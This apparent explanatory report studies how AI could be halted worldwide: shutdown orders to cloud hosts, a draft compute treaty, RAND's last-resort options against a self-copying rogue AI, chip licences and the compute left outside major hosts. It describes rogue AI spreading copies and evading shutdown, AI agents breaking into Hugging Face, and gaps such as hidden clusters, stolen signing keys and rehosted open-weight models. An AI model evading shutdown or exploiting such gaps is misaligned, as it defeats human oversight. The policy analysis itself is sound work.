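The most useful evidence would show how often serious break-ins happen per host per year at both small and large hosts, what share of customers each intruder could reach, and how often one flaw let intruders into several hosts. If small hosts were only two or three times as easy to capture, and mostly through different flaws, the case for relying on a few well-guarded large hosts to prevent a mass shutdown would be weak. If one flaw usually worked at most small hosts, spreading customers across fifty of them would add little protection.

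Public records can't yet show whether large hosts are more secure than small ones. Hosts do not always disclose flaws that they can fix without their customers' help, and break-ins that nobody notices aren't counted. Microsoft learned of its own break-in from a customer. The Board recommended that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, check every year which protections the major hosts supplying the government use, and publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. Those reports would show how well large hosts are protected, but a comparison would need similar checks on small ones.

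## Plans for halting AI everywhere at once

The June 2026 order stopped one model, and a cloud host can cut off one customer, but researchers have also designed plans to halt AI worldwide. The plans differ mainly in whether they target every large group of chips, the internet's routing systems or the chip factories. An order to the biggest cloud hosts would be quicker and less destructive than any of these plans, but it would work only while the dangerous systems run in known data centres. The most detailed worldwide plan would stop companies from training new models but leave existing ones running.

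### The capacities a halt needs

Peter Barnett and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, set out the options in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. Governments may need to restrict training, inference or post-training, which is further training of a finished model. Which of these they need to restrict depends on how late they act, since limits on training do nothing about a dangerous model that already exists.

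Barnett and his colleagues grade 35 measures by technical readiness. Inspecting data centres, monitoring them continuously and controlling chips from inside the building, for example with a kill switch, all get the highest grade, which means that no technological hurdle remains. Controls built into the chips themselves and limits on personal computers get the lowest grade, which means that not even a working prototype exists. The grades, which date from July 2025, favour a halt that works through hosts, since a host already controls the building, has an inventory of the chips and can switch them off.

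They also compare five plans for a halt, most of which need at least one measure that isn't ready. In "Last-minute Wake-up", governments do little until AI has caused severe harm, then shut down the dangerous systems in an emergency and build worldwide monitoring afterwards. This may be the most politically realistic of the five, but it leaves the least time to prepare.

### Sixteen chips and 120 days

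*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the same institute. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

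To enforce these limits, each country would have to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a facility it has declared to the coalition. Chips count as one group if they share a building or a fast network connection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

Governments would have 120 days to find the chips, register them and gather them up. To find them, they could use sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and their intelligence agencies. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owner of a small cluster might have to send it to a larger site and use it remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

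The plan sets the limit at 16 H100s because a cluster that size would be too slow for most people who want to break the ban. Running at half their top speed in a low-precision format, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same speed per chip, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. The plan is therefore weakest against clusters that are hard to find but large enough to break the ban within a fortnight. To catch these, it relies on whistleblowers and on inspections that one country can demand of another.

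At declared sites, inspectors would use cameras and power measurements, and would rerun samples of the work to check that operators had described it honestly. They could also limit the connections between chips, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. If inspectors could not confirm what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off until the inspectors could, even if nobody had proved that a particular system was dangerous.

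The draft also allows for equipment that could disable chips remotely, under a council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Both must agree to its decisions, so either could block a shutdown.

The treaty would concentrate computing even further. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because authorities can more easily watch and disable chips that are gathered in fewer places. But anyone who captured one of the remaining sites would also gain more computing power.

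### Existing models would keep running

Countries in the coalition could keep using existing models, as long as inspectors could confirm that the chips weren't doing prohibited training. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that just running existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. They accept that a model which could cause a catastrophe through inference would also need controls on inference, and that these would be more invasive. Inspectors, like hosts, would have trouble telling harmless inference from dangerous inference.

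The assumption that existing models are safe to run looks weaker since OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In Critch's production web, the harm also comes from firms using AI systems, and the firms could keep any systems that already existed when the treaty took effect.

The treaty would still make it much easier to halt inference later, because governments would have a register of nearly every large cluster, including those that the five biggest owners don't control. It would cover more clusters than an order to the hosts, but it would take months to prepare and require an agreement that, as Scher and colleagues admit, governments do not yet want.

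A halt would also have to keep up with better software. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit would have to drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year, and to less than one after three, to give the same protection. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. That research may be harder to police than chips because researchers can carry ideas in their heads, though Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

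### Last resorts against an AI that has spread

A treaty cannot stop an AI that is already copying itself around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) studied what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He considered three options: detonating nuclear weapons in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI systems to fight the rogue one.

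A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At full strength, the pulse could put 500 volts across a conductor one centimetre long, enough to destroy many small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. One explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake them for the start of a war.

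The internet is hard to shut down because it has few central points. Vermeer looked at three targets: the routing system, through which networks tell one another where to send data; the domain name system, in which a blank entry caused Amazon's October 2025 outage; and the physical equipment, such as undersea cables and the exchange points where networks connect. An AI might get round the loss of the domain name system by using numerical addresses, since names exist mainly for people's convenience. Even a complete shutdown would only disconnect copies of the AI from one another. People would still have to find and remove them, without the internet to organise the search.

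The AI tools are more speculative. One kind, "digital vermin", would multiply on the same computers as the rogue AI and use up its computing power. Another would hunt the rogue AI and delete it. This hunter would have to be capable enough to win and still obey people, and Vermeer doubts that it could do both. The hunter's main advantage is that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

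The table compares these options with an order to the large hosts, which Vermeer did not study.

| Option | What it has to reach | Effect on the AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | About 150 explosions for a tenth of the world's land | Uncertain | Ruined power grids and possible nuclear war |
| Internet routing | Nearly all the largest network operators, most of them probably outside the United States | Separates copies | Loss of banking, emergency and other services |
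| Domain name system | 12 operators of the central servers, nine of them American | May hinder copies, mostly after about a day | The same |
| Exchange points and cables | The 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables | Slows copies | The same |
| Hunter AI | Every infected machine | Could delete copies | The hunter escapes control |
| Order to the large hosts | Five companies for about 71% of AI computing | Stops copies on their machines | Loss of the hosts' other customers' services |

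Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. He recommends planning with other countries before a crisis and, above all, preventing one.

### Would an order to the hosts do better?

If the AI runs in known data centres, ordering the hosts to shut it down is clearly better than a pulse or an internet shutdown. The order stops the AI's copies, and the hosts can reverse it, even if restarting takes days. Vermeer's study excludes local measures such as cutting power to data centres, but he says they would probably be preferable to a pulse if authorities knew their targets. An order to the hosts is less disruptive than cutting power, because a host can sometimes switch off one system and leave others, such as a hospital's, running.

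Vermeer deliberately chose the case where ordering cloud hosts to shut down an AI is least effective. His rogue AI is already running on machines all over the world, or soon will be, and a host can switch off only its own computers. The order could still take away most of the fastest chips the AI might use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests tracing the remaining copies by their internet addresses, and having cloud, banking and job websites check that new customers are human, though tracing every copy may be impossible.

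Authorities should probably stop the hosts' machines first, except those reserved for defence, and interfere with the internet only if copies keep spreading. Hosts manage their machines over networks, so shutting down the internet first might make it harder for them to switch those machines off. A hunter AI would also need data centres, so halting every machine would stop the defence along with the attack.

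### Switches on the chips

Chip makers could offer a different kind of control that stays with the chip wherever it goes. The simplest version only checks the chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Virginia and the owner says the chip is too, a quick reply shows that the chip isn't in China. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip has moved, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays.

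An expiring licence could stop a smuggled chip from working, whereas a location check can only reveal it. The chip would need a new, digitally signed permission every so often, and would stop or slow down without one. The issuer could then halt AI simply by not renewing the licences.

The length of the licence determines how quickly chips stop once the issuer ends renewals. If licences last 30 days and renewals are spread evenly over the month, half the chips stop within 15 days and the rest within 30. With one-hour licences, every chip stops within the hour. But Amazon's October 2025 outage lasted 14.5 hours, and a similar fault at the issuer would then stop every AI chip in the world by accident. Three-day licences would survive such a fault and still allow a complete halt in three days. Someone who stole the signing key could keep chips running through a halt, and someone who took over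 the issuer could stop chips at every host at once, including hosts that otherwise share nothing.

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments could use them too. The objection is reasonable, and the theft of the Microsoft key described earlier supports it. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this, since Chinese officials had just questioned it about possible hidden controls in chips it sold in China.

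The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, through inspections, statements by companies, or signals from the chips. This is a weaker requirement than a kill switch. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says that Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

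Congress had not passed the measure by December 3, 2026, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) described location trackers as one of several chip proposals under consideration. Lawmakers may attach them to the annual defence bill, which President Trump would find hard to veto. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, guessed that there was up to a 65% chance of at least a couple of the proposals passing, though these might not include the trackers. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require owners to have a licence to operate advanced chips. According to Newsroom America, it would require a check before a chip could connect.

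Even a strict law would take time to have much effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand a capable government. They hope engineers could add controls to existing chips in another one or two years, if authorities already knew where the chips were. Rapid growth would also shrink the share of computing without controls. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps tripling every year and every new chip has controls, about two-thirds of capacity will have them after one year and eight-ninths after two. But Scher and colleagues object that the danger depends on how many chips remain uncontrolled, and a small share of a huge stock could still be enough to train a dangerous model.

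### What ending chip sales would do

Barnett and his colleagues also propose a moratorium on making new AI chips as one of their five plans. Only dozens of highly advanced factories make these chips, and rival countries could check that a factory had closed by using satellites and monitoring its electricity use. One country might be able to impose the moratorium alone.

But the chips already in use would keep working. Although Scher and colleagues say that an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, capacity would not fall quickly, because rapid growth makes the stock very young. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world's AI computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* cites a similar forecast of tenfold growth in two years. After several years of tripling annually, about two-thirds of all capacity is less than a year old.

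Suppose chip sales have tripled every year for many years and then stop completely. The table shows how much of the original capacity remains if every chip works for exactly three years, and if every chip works for exactly five.

| Time since sales ended | Chips last three years | Chips last five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 92% | 99% |
| 2 years | 69% | 97% |
| 3 years | 0% | 89% |
| 4 years | 0% | 67% |
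| 5 years | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from counting the chips new enough to keep working. If chips last five years, those still working two years after sales end are the ones that were under three years old when sales ended. When sales triple annually, chips under *a* years old make up (1 − 3⁻ᵃ) / (1 − 3⁻⁵) of the total, which is 97% for three years.

The sudden falls to zero are artificial, because real chips fail at different times. Owners also often replace working chips because better ones are available. If nobody could buy better ones, owners would keep their old chips longer, and capacity would decline more slowly than the table shows.

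If chip sales stopped, running capacity would rise at first, because buyers would still be installing chips they had already received. At the end of 2025, companies had bought chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, but only 12 to 16 million were running. If sales had ended then, running capacity would have grown by between 25% and 67% before it began to fall.

A moratorium would do far more to prevent growth in computing than to reduce what is already running. If capacity would otherwise have tripled each year, after two years the world would have about a ninth of what it would have had without the moratorium. In July 2025, Barnett and his colleagues suggested that this might delay dangerous AI by decades if nobody has yet built the hardware it needs. At current growth rates, every year that governments wait triples the stock of chips that a moratorium would leave running. For years,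 a moratorium would hardly affect the automated firms in a failure story.

### Why a working switch may go unused

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman discusses the episode in Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*. The board had full authority to fire Altman but gave way under pressure from people who stood to lose, including employees who were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at a reported $86 billion. Newman expects anyone who switches off a profitable AI system to face the same pressure, because customers and shareholders can see what they have lost, while the benefit to everyone else is avoiding a danger that was uncertain.

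A reader replied that the board lost because it never gave a good reason, and that a shutdown with a good reason would hold. But the people able to order a shutdown may not have a convincing reason in time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides control into noticing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Noticing can fail because the signs lag behind events, and deciding can fail because decision-makers freeze.

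RAND has tested these steps in an exercise, described in *Infinite Potential*, in which participants played senior US officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible, but they learned only in the second turn, about a week later in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack. By then the agents were spreading through computer systems around the world. A host's shutdown switch would have worked best in the first week, when officials had the least evidence for using it.

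Newman gives examples of people who failed to act in time despite good warnings. NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 despite explicit warnings about the cold, and everyone aboard died. The mayor of New Orleans put off a mandatory evacuation until the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived in 2005, and more than 70,000 people could not get out. People who do act in time get little credit. If NASA had postponed the launch, there would have been no explosion to show that the delay was necessary. For the same reason, many people would see a successful halt of AI as an expensive mistake.

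Several operators may run the same model, and anyone trying to halt it has to reach them all. Newman imagined OpenAI trying to shut down GPT-4 in 2023. It would have had to find the copies behind ChatGPT and several services for programmers, uncatalogued experiments, and the copies Microsoft ran independently. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 supports his point, since the company took ten days to find and stop every version of its own experimental models. A stopped system can also come back. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users taught it to write offensive posts, then accidentally put it back online about a week later.

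An AI system becomes harder to halt as hospitals and shops rely on it more, because officials will want more evidence before cutting it off.

Fear of rivals may be the hardest obstacle for a government. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing a halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The risk of losing a lead is a serious objection to a long halt by one country, but a weak objection to a short one. Stopping for a week would use up about 4% of a six-month lead, or about 8% of a three-month lead.

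### Smaller stops and rehearsals

Officials need less evidence to justify a less harmful stop. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. A full halt would certainly prevent it but would itself do 200 units of harm. A partial stop, perhaps of one model or of agents that can act without supervision, would do 10 units of harm and have a 50% chance of preventing the catastrophe. The full halt is justified only if the catastrophe is more than 20% likely, while the partial stop is justified above 2%. Above 38%, the full halt is the better choice. Officials who can only stop everything should therefore wait until the likelihood of catastrophe reaches 20%, and by then the AI may have spread beyond the hosts' machines.

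Newman recommends giving a government body with no stake in the business the authority to stop an AI system, like the safety officer who can destroy a rocket that goes off course. The body would use criteria written in advance, which would also address the complaint that OpenAI's board had no clear reason for acting. Companies would build the shutdown switch and practise using it. Everyone would know that any advanced AI system might go offline, so nobody should use one for a critical service. Vermeer also supports preparing in advance, because he expects quick local and national responses to be possible only if governments have already arranged them.

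A host could run a small rehearsal by announcing that it will switch off AI services in one region for an hour on a Sunday morning. It would learn which copies kept running and how long the order took to reach the machines, and customers would learn whether their fallbacks worked. Longer rehearsals, or ones with several hosts, would show how the problems grow. Rehearsals also make a real halt less disruptive, because customers who lose a service every few months have a reason to keep an alternative.

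Practicing a shutdown has risks beyond the lost hour. A switch that works smoothly is more useful to an intruder, and an AI system that can read about the drills could learn how people plan to stop it. False alarms might also lead officials to ignore a real one. Newman himself doubts that shutting AI down is a good safety plan, even with all his precautions, because events might move too fast or the AI might hide what it was doing.

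Rehearsals would help least with rivalry between countries, since a country's drills do not prove that it would stop when it mattered. Two governments could hold an hour-long drill together, with each side's inspectors in the other's data centres. This would test part of the treaty's verification system without requiring either country to give up its lead.

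## What would keep running after the large hosts stopped

If Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle all stopped their AI work, the rest of the world would still have more AI computing capacity than any one developer uses. The US government could order some of the remaining owners to stop too. Most of the others are in China or other countries that don't have to obey an American order, and they could run capable open-weight models.

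### Capacity outside the five companies

Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that the five companies owned 71% of them. The other 29% comes to 5.8 million, more than three times the 1.74 million that OpenAI used.

That ratio is somewhat too high, because OpenAI's figure counts only capacity it could use, while perhaps 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running. If other companies also owned 29% of the running capacity, they had between 3.5 and 4.6 million, or 2 to 2.7 times OpenAI's capacity. The 71% is also uncertain. Each percentage point is 200,000 H100-equivalents, so an error of five points would change the 5.8 million to 4.8 or 6.8 million.

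These figures are almost a year old. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, 65.5% of the total for the main suppliers, which makes that total about 4.5 million. Quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, companies will have bought another 33 million during 2026, bringing the world's total to about 53 million by the end of the year. Applying Epoch AI's figure of 2.6-fold annual growth in capacity to the original 20 million gives 52 million.

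If the five companies still own 71%, everyone else will have about 15 million H100-equivalents. Their share may have changed, since the TPUs that Anthropic planned to buy in 2026 alone come to about 1.4 million. If it moved by five percentage points in either direction, everyone else would have 13 to 18 million. OpenAI was on course to quadruple its capacity to about 7 million, roughly half of what everyone else would have.

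### Who owns the rest

| Owner | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Government best placed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | United States |
| SpaceX (then xAI) | 550,000 | United States |
| Tesla | 120,000 (in September) | United States |
| Chinese companies, through official sales | about 1 million | China |
| Chinese buyers of smuggled chips | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | China |
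| "Sovereign AI" projects | about 1.3 million | Canada, France, Singapore and others |
| Everyone else | about 1.3 million | Varies |

The last two rows are rough calculations from Epoch AI's data. Nvidia uses "sovereign AI" as a marketing term for computing that makes another country's AI stronger or more independent. National governments usually promote these projects, and companies own them. The projects supplied 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, when Nvidia sold roughly 9 million H100-equivalents. If they got as much computing per dollar as other customers, they received about 1.3 million. The last row is what remains of the 5.8 million, and dozens of small cloud companies probably own most of it.

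Adding CoreWeave and SpaceX, the obvious next companies, to an American order would raise the share it covers from 71% to 78%. Each further company would add little. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialised AI clouds in the United States and Europe combined.

An order that left out CoreWeave and SpaceX would also not stop the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents Colossus 1, in Memphis, from SpaceX. The site has about a quarter as much capacity as Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025. If Amazon and Google stopped hosting Claude, it could keep running there, though for fewer customers.

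Microsoft and Meta also rent machines from smaller clouds. If the two companies stopped using these machines, the owners could rent them to someone else the same week. A halt therefore has to bind the owners as well as the tenants.

A shutdown of the large hosts would also have to cover chip sales. In late 2025, manufacturers were selling 4.5 million H100-equivalents a quarter. If sales continued at that rate and all the chips went to companies outside the five large hosts, the remaining capacity would nearly double in three months, although the buyers would need buildings and electricity before they could use the chips.

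These figures exclude processors outside data centres. Tesla's cars run their driving software mostly on custom chips in the car, so they could probably keep driving themselves if every data centre in the world stopped.

### Why two governments would have to act

The United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity. China has about 10%, which leaves about 80% for the United States. The table shows roughly how much capacity would keep running after each of three halts. The last column assumes everyone's share stayed the same during 2026.

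| Who stops | Capacity left, end of 2025 | Capacity left, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The five companies | 5.8 million | 15 million |
| Every company the US government can order | 4 million | 11 million |
| Every company the US and Chinese governments can order | 2 million | 5 million |

If only the United States halted, China would have the largest share of the remaining computing. At the end of 2025 it had 1.7 to 2 million H100-equivalents, about as many as OpenAI used, though many companies shared them. No other foreign government controls nearly as much. If both countries halted, the 2 million H100-equivalents left would still be a lot of computing, but they would be spread over many countries, most of which rely on American chips.

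The gap in AI computing power between the United States and China is widening. The United States gained 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% since 2022, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

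China makes few of the chips it would need to catch up. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing in China, mainly because Nvidia's official sales there had paused. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028, as Nvidia's output grows faster.

Imports could increase China's computing capacity more quickly. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to the mainland. Washington had licensed sales of the H200, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100. If China let them all in, its capacity would grow by about a third from its level at the end of 2025.

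Chinese companies also rent computing abroad, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips they can rent as well as those inside the country. Oracle could switch off the AI capacity it rents to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but only someone in China could stop a chip in Horinger. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule makes foreign rentals harder. If Chinese companies respond by building more at home, the United States will have slowed them down but given up some of its power to stop them.

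In a joint halt, the United States would switch off about eight times as much computing as China, which may make the US government reluctant to agree. The Chinese government might like the terms better, but it would still have to believe that the American machines were off.

### Open-weight models on the surviving machines

Spare chips are more useful to someone who has a good model to run on them, and the best open-weight models are now close behind the closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, by about six.

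Other measurements give somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI finds that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Public scores may therefore overstate how capable open-weight models are. Even with a ten-month lag, the surviving machines would have models about as good as the best closed ones from early 2026.

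The largest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs at least 18 H100s, or 35 at eight bits each. The copy also needs some memory for the conversations it is handling. At 2025 prices, 18 H100s cost about $560,000.

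That is just above the limit of 16 H100s in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so the treaty would require a cluster of H100s running Kimi K3 to be registered. But newer chips have more memory. Six of Nvidia's B300s, with 288 gigabytes each, could hold the four-bit version but count as only about 15 H100-equivalents. The limit was designed to prevent training, and it works less well against people who only want to run a model.

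Most users still have good reasons to rent. A firm that needs its own copy for two hours a day would pay about $26,000 a year to rent 18 H100s at $2 an hour each, the price Epoch AI assumed for 2025. If it bought the chips, they would sit idle for the other 22 hours. Paying a host for each answer is usually even cheaper, because many customers share one copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will win a growing share of this market, especially for repetitive business tasks.

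Epoch AI notes that Google, Microsoft and Amazon all host open-weight models, so many copies would stop if these companies halted. But those copies could come back more easily than copies of closed models. A customer with a connection of one gigabit per second can download 1.4 terabytes in just over three hours, and any host with enough spare chips can then start the model without asking its developer. The main constraint would be the supply of spare chips. Rental prices had already risen by about 30% in 2026 because supplies were tight, and the remaining hosts could charge much more after a halt. The customers willing to pay the most would come back online first, and they might include whoever was running the dangerous system.

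### Europe's plan to depend less on American clouds

The June 2026 order against Anthropic alarmed European politicians. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Union relies on foreign companies for 70% of its cloud computing. European providers held about 29% of their home market in 2017, and their share has fallen since, according to *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (Inside Global Tech, 2026).

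The European Commission had already proposed a response, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), on June 3, nine days before the order. The European Parliament and the member states still had to consider it. The proposal aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by making the rules for building data centres simpler and more alike across the EU. It would also give public bodies criteria for judging whether a cloud service has enough protection from foreign control, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026).

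The proposal would change less than its aims suggest. Nolan reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would require a strong European sovereignty standard, and that suppliers from anywhere could compete for the rest. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the wider package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure. The package is supposed to attract €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission has not said exactly where the money will come from.

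To meet its target of tripling data centre capacity in five to seven years, the EU would have to grow capacity by 17% to 25% a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tripled the electrical capacity of its data centres in 2025 alone. OpenAI started from a much smaller base, and the EU target covers ordinary data centres as well as AI, but Europe's share of the world's AI computing could easily shrink even if the EU meets its target.

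More European data centres would not have kept Fable 5 available to European users in June. The order went to Anthropic, so those users would have lost the model even if it had been running on a French company's machines in Paris. To be safe from that kind of order, Europe also needs models that no American company can withdraw. It could use those of the French developer Mistral, which are behind the American ones, or an open-weight model. The most capable open-weight models are Chinese, but the Chinese government can't switch one off once a European host has downloaded it.

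### Independence makes a common halt harder

A European data centre that can keep running despite an American shutdown order could protect a hospital's software if the order was a mistake, but it could also keep a dangerous agent running if the order was justified. In one scenario, the United States hosts 80% of the world's AI, China hosts 10%, and ten other countries host 1% each. In a second, those ten countries have built up to 4% each, the American share is 50%, and China's is still 10%. In both, each government agrees to a proposed halt with probability 0.9, independently of the others.

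| | Concentrated world | Spread-out world |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity lost if the United States wrongly stops everything it hosts | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of a halt that covers at least 95% of capacity | 81% | 60% |
| Capacity left to one small country that refuses | 1% | 4% |

At the end of 2026, 4% of the world's computing capacity would be about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI used a year earlier. One country's refusal to shut down would therefore matter much more if capacity were spread out. Governments would also watch one another, and a country with 4% would have more to gain by keeping its computers running while everyone else's were off.

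Each time the United States uses its power to shut down AI systems, it may leave more of them outside its reach. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that acting alone could increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to rely less on American AI later. An order that takes one model offline for eighteen days may make a later, more important order reach fewer machines. This is a good reason to save such orders for serious cases and to consult allies first.

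New independent computing capacity is less of an obstacle to a common halt when its location is known and a government can order it to stop. Ten national clouds would require ten more negotiations, but anyone trying to stop thousands of private clusters would first have to find them. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool its computing with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Such a pool could protect all its members from an American cut-off, and if they gave one body the authority to stop it, a common halt would need only one more agreement.

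Countries could also keep only their essential services independent. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, thinks Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models that run in small data centres instead of trying to match American ones. Hospitals and power grids could use these models while the largest clusters everywhere were switched off. But inspectors would have to check what the small data centres were running, since 18 H100 chips are already enough to run a copy of Kimi K3.
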